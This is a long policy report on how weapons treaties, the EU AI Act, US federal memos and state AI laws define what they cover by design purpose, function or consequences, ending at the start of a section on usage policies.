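The chemical convention's inspectors use three lists, called schedules, to decide where to look first. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with few peaceful uses, and a country may hold at most one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with moderate industrial uses, including an ingredient of mustard gas that also goes into some inks. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, and a government must declare a factory's output once it passes 30 tonnes a year. Export-control lists cover many of the same substances, but governments use them to license sales.

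A chemical can count as a weapon because of how it is used, even if it is not listed in the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Chlorine is not listed, but investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons treated its use in the Syrian town of Douma in 2018 as a chemical weapons attack. They concluded in January 2023 that there were reasonable grounds to believe a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped chlorine cylinders on the town, killing 43 people.

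The schedules changed after somebody used a Novichok, one of a family of Soviet-era nerve agents, to poison the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The general purpose criterion already made that use illegal, but the schedules did not mention Novichoks, so governments did not have to declare them and inspectors could not routinely check for them. In November 2019 the member states accepted two proposals for new Schedule 1 entries, one from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and one from Russia. These first additions to the schedules took effect in June 2020 and extended the checking without changing the prohibition.

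Starting with a broad rule and adding a list works better than the lists and catch-all controls used for exports, because a gap in the list delays inspection but does not make anything legal.

### What the designer meant

The 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons bans lasers based on what they were designed to do. States chose this test because armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and many of these lasers can damage an eye. A ban on every laser that could blind someone would have taken away equipment that no army would give up. The protocol is one of several under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with separate rules for different weapons.

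The protocol bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whether that is their only combat function or one of several. It expressly excludes blindness that is a side effect of legitimate military use. Permanent blindness can be measured, roughly as sight below 20/200 on an eye chart with no prospect of recovery, but legality depends on what the weapon was designed to do. A rangefinder that blinds a soldier by accident remains legal, while a laser weapon built to blind is illegal even if it never hits anyone.

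The words "one of their combat functions" mean that a maker cannot make a blinding weapon legal by giving it a second function. The design test also suited lasers because the evidence of what they were designed to do was unusually open. In 1995 the Chinese arms maker Norinco was marketing a portable laser partly for injuring enemy soldiers' eyes.

The earlier Protocol on Incendiary Weapons (1980) has a weaker version of the test. It covers munitions "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or burn people, such as napalm bombs, and excludes those with "incidental incendiary effects", such as smoke shells, tracers and flares. The protocol restricts where armies may use incendiary weapons but does not ban them altogether.

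The standard objection to this definition concerns white phosphorus, which catches fire in air and gives off thick white smoke that hides troops. It also sticks to skin and can burn down to the bone. Manufacturers design most white phosphorus shells to make smoke, so the shells generally fall outside the protocol. In Fallujah in 2004, American artillery crews fired white phosphorus at insurgents in trenches to drive them into the open, then hit them with high explosive. The United States had not yet joined the protocol, but the shells would probably have fallen outside it anyway, because the definition depends on what a shell was mainly designed to do, however gunners use it.

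Campaigners have long asked for a definition based on effects, which would cover any munition that burns people. Armies reply that smoke saves soldiers' lives, that an effects test would also cover tracers and flares, and that the ordinary law of war already forbids firing anything at civilians. The argument about smoke is a good one, but it would justify only an exception for smoke used in open country, away from civilians, and the existing wording exempts much more.

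When the United States joined in 2009, it reserved the right to use incendiary weapons on military targets among civilians if it judged that this would cause fewer casualties than the alternatives. That reservation replaces a rule about design and location with the attacker's own comparison of consequences.

### Counting the bomblets

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives called submunitions over a wide area. Many fail to explode on landing and can kill people years later. During negotiations for the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, some governments wanted to keep models with a low failure rate, but makers measured those rates on test ranges. Israel's M85 submunition had a self-destruct mechanism and a claimed failure rate of about 1%, but a 2007 field study by Norwegian People's Aid and others found that about 10% had failed in southern Lebanon.

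The convention therefore uses features that an inspector can find by taking a munition apart. Article 2(2)(c) exempts a munition that avoids "indiscriminate area effects" and the danger from duds by having all of these characteristics:

- fewer than ten explosive submunitions
- more than four kilograms of weight in each submunition
- a design that lets each submunition "detect and engage a single target object"
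- an electronic self-destruct mechanism in each submunition
- an electronic feature that deactivates each submunition if it fails to explode

The drafters started from an effect and translated it into five conditions on hardware. Manufacturers can design products to meet these conditions, as Nvidia did with the American chip thresholds, but a shell that meets all five lacks most of what made cluster munitions dangerous to civilians. The German SMArt 155 and the Franco-Swedish BONUS, artillery shells that each release two submunitions, qualify for the exemption.

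### Who or what sets off a mine

The American Claymore is a small box that fires hundreds of steel balls in one direction. If a soldier sets it off with a hand-held switch, the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 does not cover it. If the soldier attaches a tripwire, it becomes a banned anti-personnel mine, because the definition covers a mine "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The treaty therefore treats the same explosive and steel balls differently depending on whether a soldier or the victim triggers them.

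Anti-vehicle mines caused the dispute. The treaty does not cover mines designed for "a vehicle as opposed to a person", even if they have anti-handling devices, which set off the mine when someone tampers with it. But some anti-vehicle mines have tripwires or tilt rods (thin upright poles that set off the mine when pushed over), and a person walking through long grass can trigger either.

Many member states and the Red Cross hold that a mine which a person can set off by accident is an anti-personnel mine, whatever its maker calls it. They can point out that the 1996 CCW rules on mines covered only those "primarily designed" to explode near a person, and that the negotiators of the Mine Ban Treaty deliberately dropped the word "primarily". Other members, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, have held that the treaty does not apply to anti-vehicle mines at all, and they can point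 to its phrase "as opposed to a person".

For a tripwire, the first view is much more convincing. Any engineer knows that a leg can trigger the wire just as a wheel can, so a claim to have designed it only for vehicles is hard to believe. The choice is less clear for a fuse that needs the weight of a car.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

The most influential national definition of an autonomous weapon system is in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon cites. The directive defines it as a system that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The original 2012 text had "human operator". The version of 25 January 2023 dropped "human", but Sari (2026), in a paper on target selection, notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so the change makes no difference.

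This definition is based on function, so it can cover a missile or a robot dog, with or without AI software. The directive doesn't ban the weapons it defines, but it requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve many of these systems before development and again before use.

A group of experts from CCW member states adopted an international definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems in Geneva on 4 September 2026, after three years of work. According to the international lawyer Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the definition covers a combination of weapons and other components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". The engagement must happen "in a way that results in loss of life" and without intervention by a human operating the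 system.

According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record hours before the adoption that the definition did not depend on a system's design purpose or primary function. He added that the group had considered proposals to include such tests but had not adopted them. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that Ireland had opposed adding "designed to", calling it another loophole. That concern is reasonable given the cases of white phosphorus and tripwires.

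The drawback of a capability test is its breadth. EJIL: Talk! gives the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. An earlier draft required components to be "functionally integrated" with the weapon, which excluded the station because the battery can fire without it. The final wording requires only that the parts operate together. Read literally, it could cover sensors and software that might only send data to a weapon, and states might then have to review the legality of each one as if it were a weapon. The chair maintained that the new phrase meant the same as the old one.

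A system falls outside the definition if the people planning or carrying out an attack have themselves determined the specific target or group of targets. In the United Nations transcript for 1 September, Norway gave the examples of an enemy vehicle with a known licence plate and a particular convoy of tanks on a particular road. If the operator chooses only a category, such as enemy tanks, and the machine finds the individual tanks, the system is still autonomous.

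On that reading, the SMArt 155 and the BONUS may well be autonomous weapons. Gunners choose an area, and the submunitions search it for vehicles and fire. The sensors that help exempt these shells from the cluster munition ban could bring them under a future treaty on autonomous weapons.

Brazil and Ireland worried that even if a person identifies a convoy correctly, that judgement becomes less reliable the longer the weapon flies. So Brazil wanted the exclusion to apply only if people had also determined the moment of the engagement or, as it later proposed, the circumstances. China objected that weapons triggered by their targets have existed since the First World War, and nobody can fix in advance the moment when they fire. Requiring people to determine the moment would therefore bring in many weapons that China does not consider autonomous, such as old-fashioned mines.

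### Function, control or effect

Governments in Geneva disagreed about how to word the definition and about what a future agreement should require of the weapons it covers.

| Proposal | What it turns on | Among its backers |
|---|---|---|
| Cover systems that identify, select and engage targets by themselves, without a separate test of lethality | Function | France, Ireland, Belgium |
| Cover them only if they do so "with lethal force" | Function and effect | United States, Israel, Greece, Japan, South Korea |
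| Require human judgement and control | Human control | African Group, European Union, Stop Killer Robots |
| Ban systems whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Effect | European Union, Nigeria |
| Ban systems that target people | Type of target | Sri Lanka, Holy See |

According to the United Nations transcript for the morning of 31 August, France argued that the definition should not include lethality because the law of war does not define the term. Belgium feared that "lethal force" would leave out cyber weapons and less-than-lethal weapons. Norway, Canada and Denmark preferred "force" alone. The adopted phrase about loss of life largely followed the American position, but a companion clause keeps a system capable of killing within the definition even when its users only damage objects or injure people.

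The argument over human control was harder to settle. The United States accepts that people must make judgements before an attack, but it denies that "human control" is a legal standard. Its delegate said that weapons have had automated controls for decades and that these controls can carry out a judgement a person made earlier. Turkey also denied that current law requires human control of the use of force. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots accepted that people need not supervise a weapon constantly but wanted a limit on how many attacks it could make by itself. The chair had proposed deleting that limit from the draft, and Turkey supported the deletion because fixing a number in advance would not suit groups of weapons working together.

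The Americans are probably right about existing law, since anti-missile guns and homing torpedoes have long fired or steered without a person approving each step. That does not settle whether new weapons need a new rule. If automatic limits can count as control, the requirement excludes very little, because almost any weapon has such limits. Numerical limits would make the requirement more definite. *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the expert group GGE on LAWS, listed measures such as limits on an operation's duration, area and number of engagements, which a commander can set and an investigator can check afterwards. It also proposed confining the weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects, but that measure was no longer in the text by the end of August.

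The same draft would have prohibited using a system if its "effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. This rule is based on consequences, and it is less controversial than human control mainly because existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. Critics can fairly ask what it adds, but defenders can answer that an explicit rule would make a government test how a weapon behaves before buying it, whereas the general law is mostly invoked after something has gone wrong.

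The simplest proposal to state is Sri Lanka's, which would ban machines that target people and leave those that target missiles or empty vehicles to other rules. But a machine that aims at tanks also kills their crews, so drafters would have to decide whether a tank with people inside counts as an object. The Holy See would also ban systems whose use can be expected to cause incidental civilian deaths.

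### The mount under these tests

The law treats the camera-guided mount differently depending on what is attached to it. Water is not toxic and a fire nozzle is not designed as a weapon, so none of these treaties covers the nozzle, even if police turn it on a crowd. The herbicide sprayer is lawful on weeds because farming is a permitted purpose, but if someone uses it to poison people, the liquid becomes a chemical weapon, regardless of the aiming software. None of the treaties bans an ordinary gun. In a war, the September definition would cover the mount with a gun if it could find and kill people whom no operator had specifically chosen, even on a day when soldiers used it only to start avalanches. The definition would not cover the mount if an operator chose each specific target. Both the Geneva definition and the American directive assume that the attachment has already been classed as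 a weapon, so they don't settle whether a water jet strong enough to kill is one.

### What the November 2026 conference decided

The September definition is not law. The expert group sent it to a conference of the CCW's member states, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross had urged governments not to weaken the definition in a working paper (ICRC, 2026). According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), more than 70 states accepted the group's text as a basis for negotiations. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting those negotiations.

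About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*. The CCW decides by consensus among 128 parties, so one objection can block a decision. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the draft at about two in the morning on the last night would still have had states "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold writes for Lex International, which supports a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports that states will "elaborate" a possible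 accord by 2028, with no commitment to make it binding.

Some observers and former military officials told Farge that states should be ready to consider a process outside the CCW. Governments negotiated both the Mine Ban Treaty and the Convention on Cluster Munitions that way after the CCW had failed to produce a ban, and they could write much stricter definitions because they did not need consensus. But the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have joined neither treaty, and a similar agreement on autonomous weapons would probably leave out several of the countries most active in building them.

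## How do rules based on consequences work before anyone is hurt?

The diplomats in Geneva argued over how far a rule on autonomous weapons should depend on a weapon's effects. One difficulty is that nobody sees those effects until someone uses the weapon, and civilian safety law has the same problem. A government can wait until a machine hurts somebody and then make the people responsible pay (liability). If it wants precautions beforehand, someone has to predict the harm, and that person often works for the company selling the machine.

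### Paying afterwards or preventing beforehand

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four conditions that affect the choice between holding companies liable for harm and regulating safety in advance: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

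Liability works well when the company knows more than the officials do. The operator of a recycling plant knows where its staff walk at night, so it can judge better than a ministry where it is safe to point a water cannon. Courts also deal only with accidents that happen, while inspectors spend much of their time on machines that would never have hurt anyone. Regulation works better if the company is too poor to pay or if victims cannot tell who harmed them.

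Suppose that a cannon accident would do €2 million of harm, that the owner has €200,000, and that the victim has a 50% chance of suing successfully. A safeguard that lowers the probability of the accident by one percentage point prevents €20,000 of expected harm but saves the owner only €1,000 in expected damages. An owner who considers only money will not pay €5,000 for the safeguard, although it prevents four times that much expected harm.

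Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk by the right amount, and that using both is generally better. The regulator does not know how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one minimum safety standard for all of them. In his model, this standard is lower than it would be without liability, because the threat of a lawsuit makes the most dangerous firms do more than the standard requires.

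This mixed approach suits AI-controlled machines fairly well. Their makers usually know far more about the software than officials do. But a hobbyist with a motorised rifle mount may be unable to pay a victim compensation, and someone who falls ill after herbicide drifts over a fence may never learn which sprayer it came from.

### Grading harm in advance

Engineers have long estimated future harm. The international standard ISO 13849 covers the parts of a machine's control system that protect people, such as a sensor that stops a robot arm when somebody steps too close. *Determination of Required Performance Level (PLr)*, by the German sensor manufacturer SICK, describes three judgements a designer makes about each protective function.

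Severity is rated S1 for a slight injury that normally heals, and S2 for death or an injury that normally does not heal. Exposure is F1 if people are in danger rarely or briefly, and F2 if often or for long periods. Avoidance is P1 if a person could escape under specific conditions, and P2 if escape is barely possible. Together, these three ratings determine the required performance level, from a (the least demanding) to e (the most demanding).

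The camera-guided water nozzle might have a protective function that closes the valve when a person walks into range. Each performance level limits how often that function may fail dangerously, which here means that the valve stays open when it should close.

| Situation | Severity | Exposure | Avoidance | Level | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak jet, people seldom nearby, easy to step aside | S1 | F1 | P1 | a | Fewer than 100 |
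| Strong jet, people seldom nearby, possible to step aside | S2 | F1 | P1 | c | Fewer than 3 |
| Strong jet, people often nearby, possible to step aside | S2 | F2 | P1 | d | Fewer than 1 |
| Strong jet, people often nearby, no time to step aside | S2 | F2 | P2 | e | Fewer than 0.1 |

For a powerful cannon in a plant that is empty at night, the function must meet level c, because the jet could blind somebody but staff are rarely there and can see the nozzle turning. A designer can often reach level c with one reliable sensor and one valve. If the plant adds a night shift, exposure changes from F1 to F2 and the required level rises to d. The designer will then usually need two channels that check each other, so that a single fault cannot disable the function.

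A difference of a few minutes can change the judgement. Under the standard's 2015 edition, a designer may generally choose F1 if people face the danger for no more than a twentieth of the operating time and no more than once every 15 minutes. A twentieth of an eight-hour shift is 24 minutes, so a manager who estimates that cleaners spend 20 minutes near the cannon can justify a cheaper design than one who estimates 30, though perhaps neither has timed them. The same edition lets a designer lower the level by one step if there is good reason to think the hazardous event is improbable.

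A standard can avoid these arguments by setting one level for everybody. The 2011 standard for industrial robots generally required level d with two channels, however small the robot. KAN (2023), a German body that represents workplace safety interests in standard-setting, argued that the revised version should base each level on a risk assessment instead of a rigid requirement. This argument is a good one for slow, light robot arms that can only bruise someone, but an inspector then has to check the assessment as well as the robot.

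An optimistic risk assessment can let a dangerous design into use, as happened with Boeing's 737 MAX. Its MCAS software could push the nose down by moving part of the tail. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a false activation within about four seconds, so it graded the failure below "catastrophic". A catastrophic grade would have ruled out a design in which one fault could cause the failure, but MCAS relied on a single sensor. According to the US House transportation committee's final report (2020), a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had found the result catastrophic. In the terms of ISO 13849, Boeing had in effect chosen P1 (avoiding the harm is possible under specific conditions) where the evidence pointed to P2 (avoiding it is scarcely possible). Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

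Failure rates also work better for parts such as valves and relays than for AI models. Relays fail at random, and engineers can estimate how often. A recognition model trained only on images of people standing up may miss every person lying down, and a second copy would miss them too. Designers therefore often leave the model out of the protective function and use a laser scanner or a mechanical pressure limiter instead.

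Users can defeat even a well-designed function if it slows them down, for instance by taping over a sensor. Germany's accident insurers estimated in 2006 that workers had tampered with about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines. The standard's current edition (ISO, 2023) has a clause on minimising the motivation to do this, which is probably more useful than adding another warning label.

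### What the EU AI Act bans

The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to AI in general. It bans a few practices (listed in Article 5), requires precautions for systems it classes as high-risk, and puts few restrictions on most other AI. One ban covers AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect of" materially distorting people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

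The European Commission's original proposal covered only systems intended to change people's behaviour. Lawmakers added the word "effect" to cover unintended changes too, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the ban does not require human intent to deceive. A company therefore can't defend a manipulative chatbot merely by showing that nobody wanted the result. It can still argue that the chatbot's techniques were not "purposefully manipulative", as the text requires.

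Two newer bans, in force since 2 December 2026, apply different tests to sellers and users. They cover AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act, prohibits companies from selling a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. It also prohibits them from selling a system that lacks reasonable safeguards if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A user breaks the bans only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

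This division is sensible because the seller can test the system before anyone misuses it, while a user who gets such an image by accident has done nothing worth punishing. A similar rule for the camera-guided mount would hold its manufacturer responsible if the mount were easy to convert to a gun, even if it was marketed only for irrigation.

### Safety components

Most of the Act's obligations concern high-risk systems. A system can become high-risk in two ways, one of which is through product law. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside body to assess that product before sale.

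Under the Act, a component counts as a safety component if it meets either of two tests. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) call one test "intent based" and the other "consequences and risk based". A component meets the intent test if its provider, usually the developer, intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. It meets the consequence test if its failure would endanger people or property.

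The European Commission gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Saving fuel is not a safety purpose, but the AI is a safety component if its failure could cause carbon monoxide, a fire or an explosion. Software that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because its failure would leave people cold or with a larger bill. The provider controls the result of a test based on purpose, because it writes the description of that purpose, but it has much less control over the physical effects of a failure.

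The European Commission's AI Act help site gives an example close to the herbicide sprayer. It treats AI that chooses where to spray chemicals on farmland as a safety component, because the AI might not account for people nearby. It does not treat AI that optimises irrigation as one. The same mount could therefore change category when the farmer switches between chemicals and water, which is a better result than most hardware rules would give. However, the irrigation example assumes a gentle flow, so a jet at the pressure of a fire cannon would need its own assessment.

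The July 2026 amendments were meant to clarify the definition. They exclude AI that companies use solely for aspects of convenience, automation or performance unrelated to safety, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The definition also covers damage to property, but this exception doesn't mention it. AI whose failure could damage only property, such as by burning down an empty shed, is therefore now hard to classify.

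A safety component must also meet the condition about outside assessment. EU machinery law requires that assessment for a fairly short list of machines, which does not include ordinary crop sprayers. From 20 January 2027 the list will include machines in which a "self-evolving" machine-learning system performs a safety function. A sprayer may therefore need no outside assessment even if its targeting software could poison a passer-by, but may need it if the maker adds software to detect passers-by. This is a poor incentive, although the maker could use an ordinary sensor instead. Lawyers also disagree about whether a model that stops learning before sale counts as self-evolving.

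The amendments also moved machinery to a part of the Act where most of the Act's requirements no longer apply to it directly. The Commission has to write corresponding requirements into machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The change was meant to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules.

### Listed uses and self-assessment

The other route to high-risk status is a list of uses in Annex III of the Act. It includes marking exams, choosing job applicants, judging creditworthiness and some police work, as well as safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The drafters decided in advance that these uses were risky enough, so a provider does not have to estimate the harm.

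The police entries mostly concern judgements about people and evidence, such as predicting whether somebody will reoffend, and none mentions the use of force. EU machinery law excludes weapons and machines specially built for the police. An AI-aimed police water cannon may therefore be covered by neither the list nor the machinery law, even though it could blind someone, while a program that marks exams is on the list. Other laws still limit what the police may do with the cannon, but the gap is serious in an act that is meant to regulate according to risk.

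The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold for military, defence or national security purposes, such as an army's cannon, according to Bird & Bird's *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide*. The exclusion covers only systems used exclusively for those purposes, so the Act can apply to a system that soldiers lend to the police for ordinary law enforcement.

Under Article 6(3), a provider can also decide for itself that a system on the Annex III list is exempt because it poses no significant risk. This may be because, for example, the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, or prepares material for someone else's assessment. Systems that profile people are never exempt. The provider records its reasons and enters the system in a public EU database.

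In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing the database entry for exempted systems. Parliament and the member states kept a shorter entry, which must still name the condition the provider relies on but no longer has to summarize the grounds. Authorities can ask for the full assessment, but journalists and competitors can see only that a company has claimed the exemption and under which condition. If an authority finds that a provider misclassified a system to avoid the rules, it can fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

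These rules do not apply yet, so nobody knows how honestly providers will classify their systems. Under a similar rule in New York City, employers have had to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, but only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the employers decide whether theirs does. Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer that decides its tool is not covered does not have to tell anyone. The European database should at least show who has made that decision.

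Many wrong classifications will also be honest mistakes. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German research group, classified 106 business AI systems under drafts of the EU AI Act. It rated 18% as high-risk and could not tell whether another 40% were.

### Disclaimers and general-purpose models

How the Act treats a system depends largely on its intended purpose as stated in the provider's own materials, much as in device law. The Act's term for predictable uses outside that purpose is "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and pointing a fire nozzle at a colleague as a joke is an example. Such misuse does not normally make a system high-risk, but a provider of a high-risk system has to plan for it.

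General-purpose models fit this scheme badly because their providers advertise them for almost everything. In *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that some providers were already trying to reduce their obligations by excluding high-risk uses in their usage policies. A developer could then sell a model to everyone while stating that it is not intended for the uses that would bring costly obligations.

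Under the draft guidelines, the European Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it. The exclusions have to be clear, concrete and consistent in all the provider's materials.

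Smith (2026) states that reading of the draft in the title of *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*. In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, abeldantas reports the industry's objection that nearly every general model would then be high-risk, since a customer can use one for anything. abeldantas replies that a provider can avoid the classification by actually limiting the high-risk uses.

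That reply is right about the text, but the draft leaves open how much a provider must do to enforce its own limits. The draft also relies partly on whether a high-risk use is "feasible and reasonably foreseeable", which brings foreseeable misuse into the definition of purpose. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. That court relied on the maker's purpose in the BioSemi case, so a provider with consistent documents might succeed there.

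Responsibility can also move to the customer. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. For example, a robot maker would take on these duties if it turned a general vision model into the device that stops a robot arm. The original provider then has to supply documents, describe known failures and give the technical access needed for testing. Since the July amendments, it can be fined if it does not.

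The original provider has no such duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A disclaimer is therefore useful to the provider even if regulators enforce the draft guidelines strictly. The robot maker might then have to certify a model it cannot examine, though it could choose a different supplier instead.

### Later dates

Lawmakers have postponed most of the high-risk rules.

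| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original bans, including manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| New bans on sexual images | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The main reason was a lack of technical standards, which turn a phrase such as "appropriate level of accuracy" into something a company can test. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, only in October 2026. The others are still in development.

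The delay is reasonable, since companies can hardly build to standards that nobody has written. The treatment of older systems is harder to defend. A system already on the market when the rules start is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, and under the July regulation this exemption covers the whole type and model. If a company sells a single unit before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but there is no such date for systems sold to private buyers. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to sell a system early and avoid significant changes to its design.

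### A list for federal agencies

The US government similarly combined a definition with a list in rules for its own use of AI. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (M-24-10), required minimum precautions for AI that could significantly affect safety or people's rights. It also listed uses that agencies had to presume could have such effects. The safety list included controlling the movements of robots in places such as workplaces and schools, applying kinetic force, delivering chemical agents and moving vehicles.

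A practical way to write a consequence-based rule is to presume that any machine that applies force is harmful. An agency that wanted an AI-guided water cannon would not have to start by estimating how many people it might injure, because a strong jet applies force. If the agency thought its machine was harmless, a senior official could overrule the presumption but would have to give reasons.

The Trump administration replaced the memorandum with M-25-21 in April 2025. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) describes a single "high-impact AI" category instead of separate ones for rights and safety. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* quotes the new definition, which covers AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect human health and safety, among other things. Safety functions in critical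 infrastructure and the transport of chemical agents are still among the uses presumed to be high-impact, according to IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*.

Moving robots also remain on the list, but only if they could cause significant injury. This sensibly exempts robot vacuum cleaners, but it again requires the agency to estimate the harm. The term "principal basis" is also open to dispute, because an agency can say that an employee makes the real decision and the AI only advises. How often employees reject the AI's advice would be good evidence of whether that is true.

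Agencies may also waive the precautions, but the OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires them to report their waivers and, with limited exceptions, to list their AI uses every year. The Federation of American Scientists warns that smaller agencies may struggle to develop safeguards because the system now depends more on each agency's money and technical staff. Neither memorandum restricts a private company that builds the same robot for a private customer.

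### Thresholds in deaths and dollars

California's and New York's laws on developers of the most powerful AI models cover much larger harms. These laws define the disaster they are meant to prevent by a number of casualties or an amount of damage.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | 100 or more |
| Or damage | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion |
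| Ways the AI could contribute | Expert help with weapons of mass destruction; a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; escape from control | Weapons of mass destruction; a serious crime without meaningful human intervention |

New York's original text also banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that removed this ban and largely replaced the act's text with California's. The amended law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. California's law, which has applied since the start of 2026, mainly requires large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

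An AI-controlled rifle or water cannon would rarely reach these numbers. California's law counts casualties from a single incident, so sixty robots that each injured one person on different days would not count as a catastrophe. The legislature wanted the law to deal with rare disasters and leave ordinary accidents to other laws. The duty to report incidents starts much lower, at a loss of control over a model that causes any death or bodily injury.

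The law is harder to apply than its precise numbers make it look. Victims can be counted afterwards, but nobody can measure in advance how likely a model is to contribute to more than 50 deaths. California lets each large developer choose its own tests and thresholds for deciding when a model might be that dangerous. The developer's judgement about its own product therefore matters more than the choice of the figure 50.

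Weeks later, in February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own safety plan required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said the plan's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also act by themselves over long periods. That explanation may be true, but it shows a weakness in the law. Unless the state attorney general sues, a company that writes its own plan can also say afterwards what the plan meant.

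### When someone is hurt anyway

No assessment prevents every accident. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless. If the technology's complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it.

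Under the directive, a court also presumes that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question. Postponing the AI Act's high-risk requirements therefore makes some lawsuits harder, because victims cannot cite a breach of them until 2027 or 2028.

Disclaimers are much weaker here than under the AI Act. A manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person, and a court considers how people could reasonably be expected to use the product. If a camera-guided irrigation nozzle blinds a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the nozzle's manufacturer and, if its vision model was faulty, possibly the model's supplier. If the owner had replaced the nozzle with a gun, the manufacturer would have a good defence, since a person who substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer.

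The directive still leaves gaps. In most countries, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, an argument AI model makers may be tempted to use. The rules do not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The Commission also proposed a separate directive to help people sue over careless uses of AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

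A US federal discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would combine liability with regulation. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the draft would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. A developer could not escape liability by showing that it never wanted the model to do what it did. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials block dangerous models. It has one Republican backer and is not law, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed.

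## What do AI companies' usage policies forbid, and on what basis?

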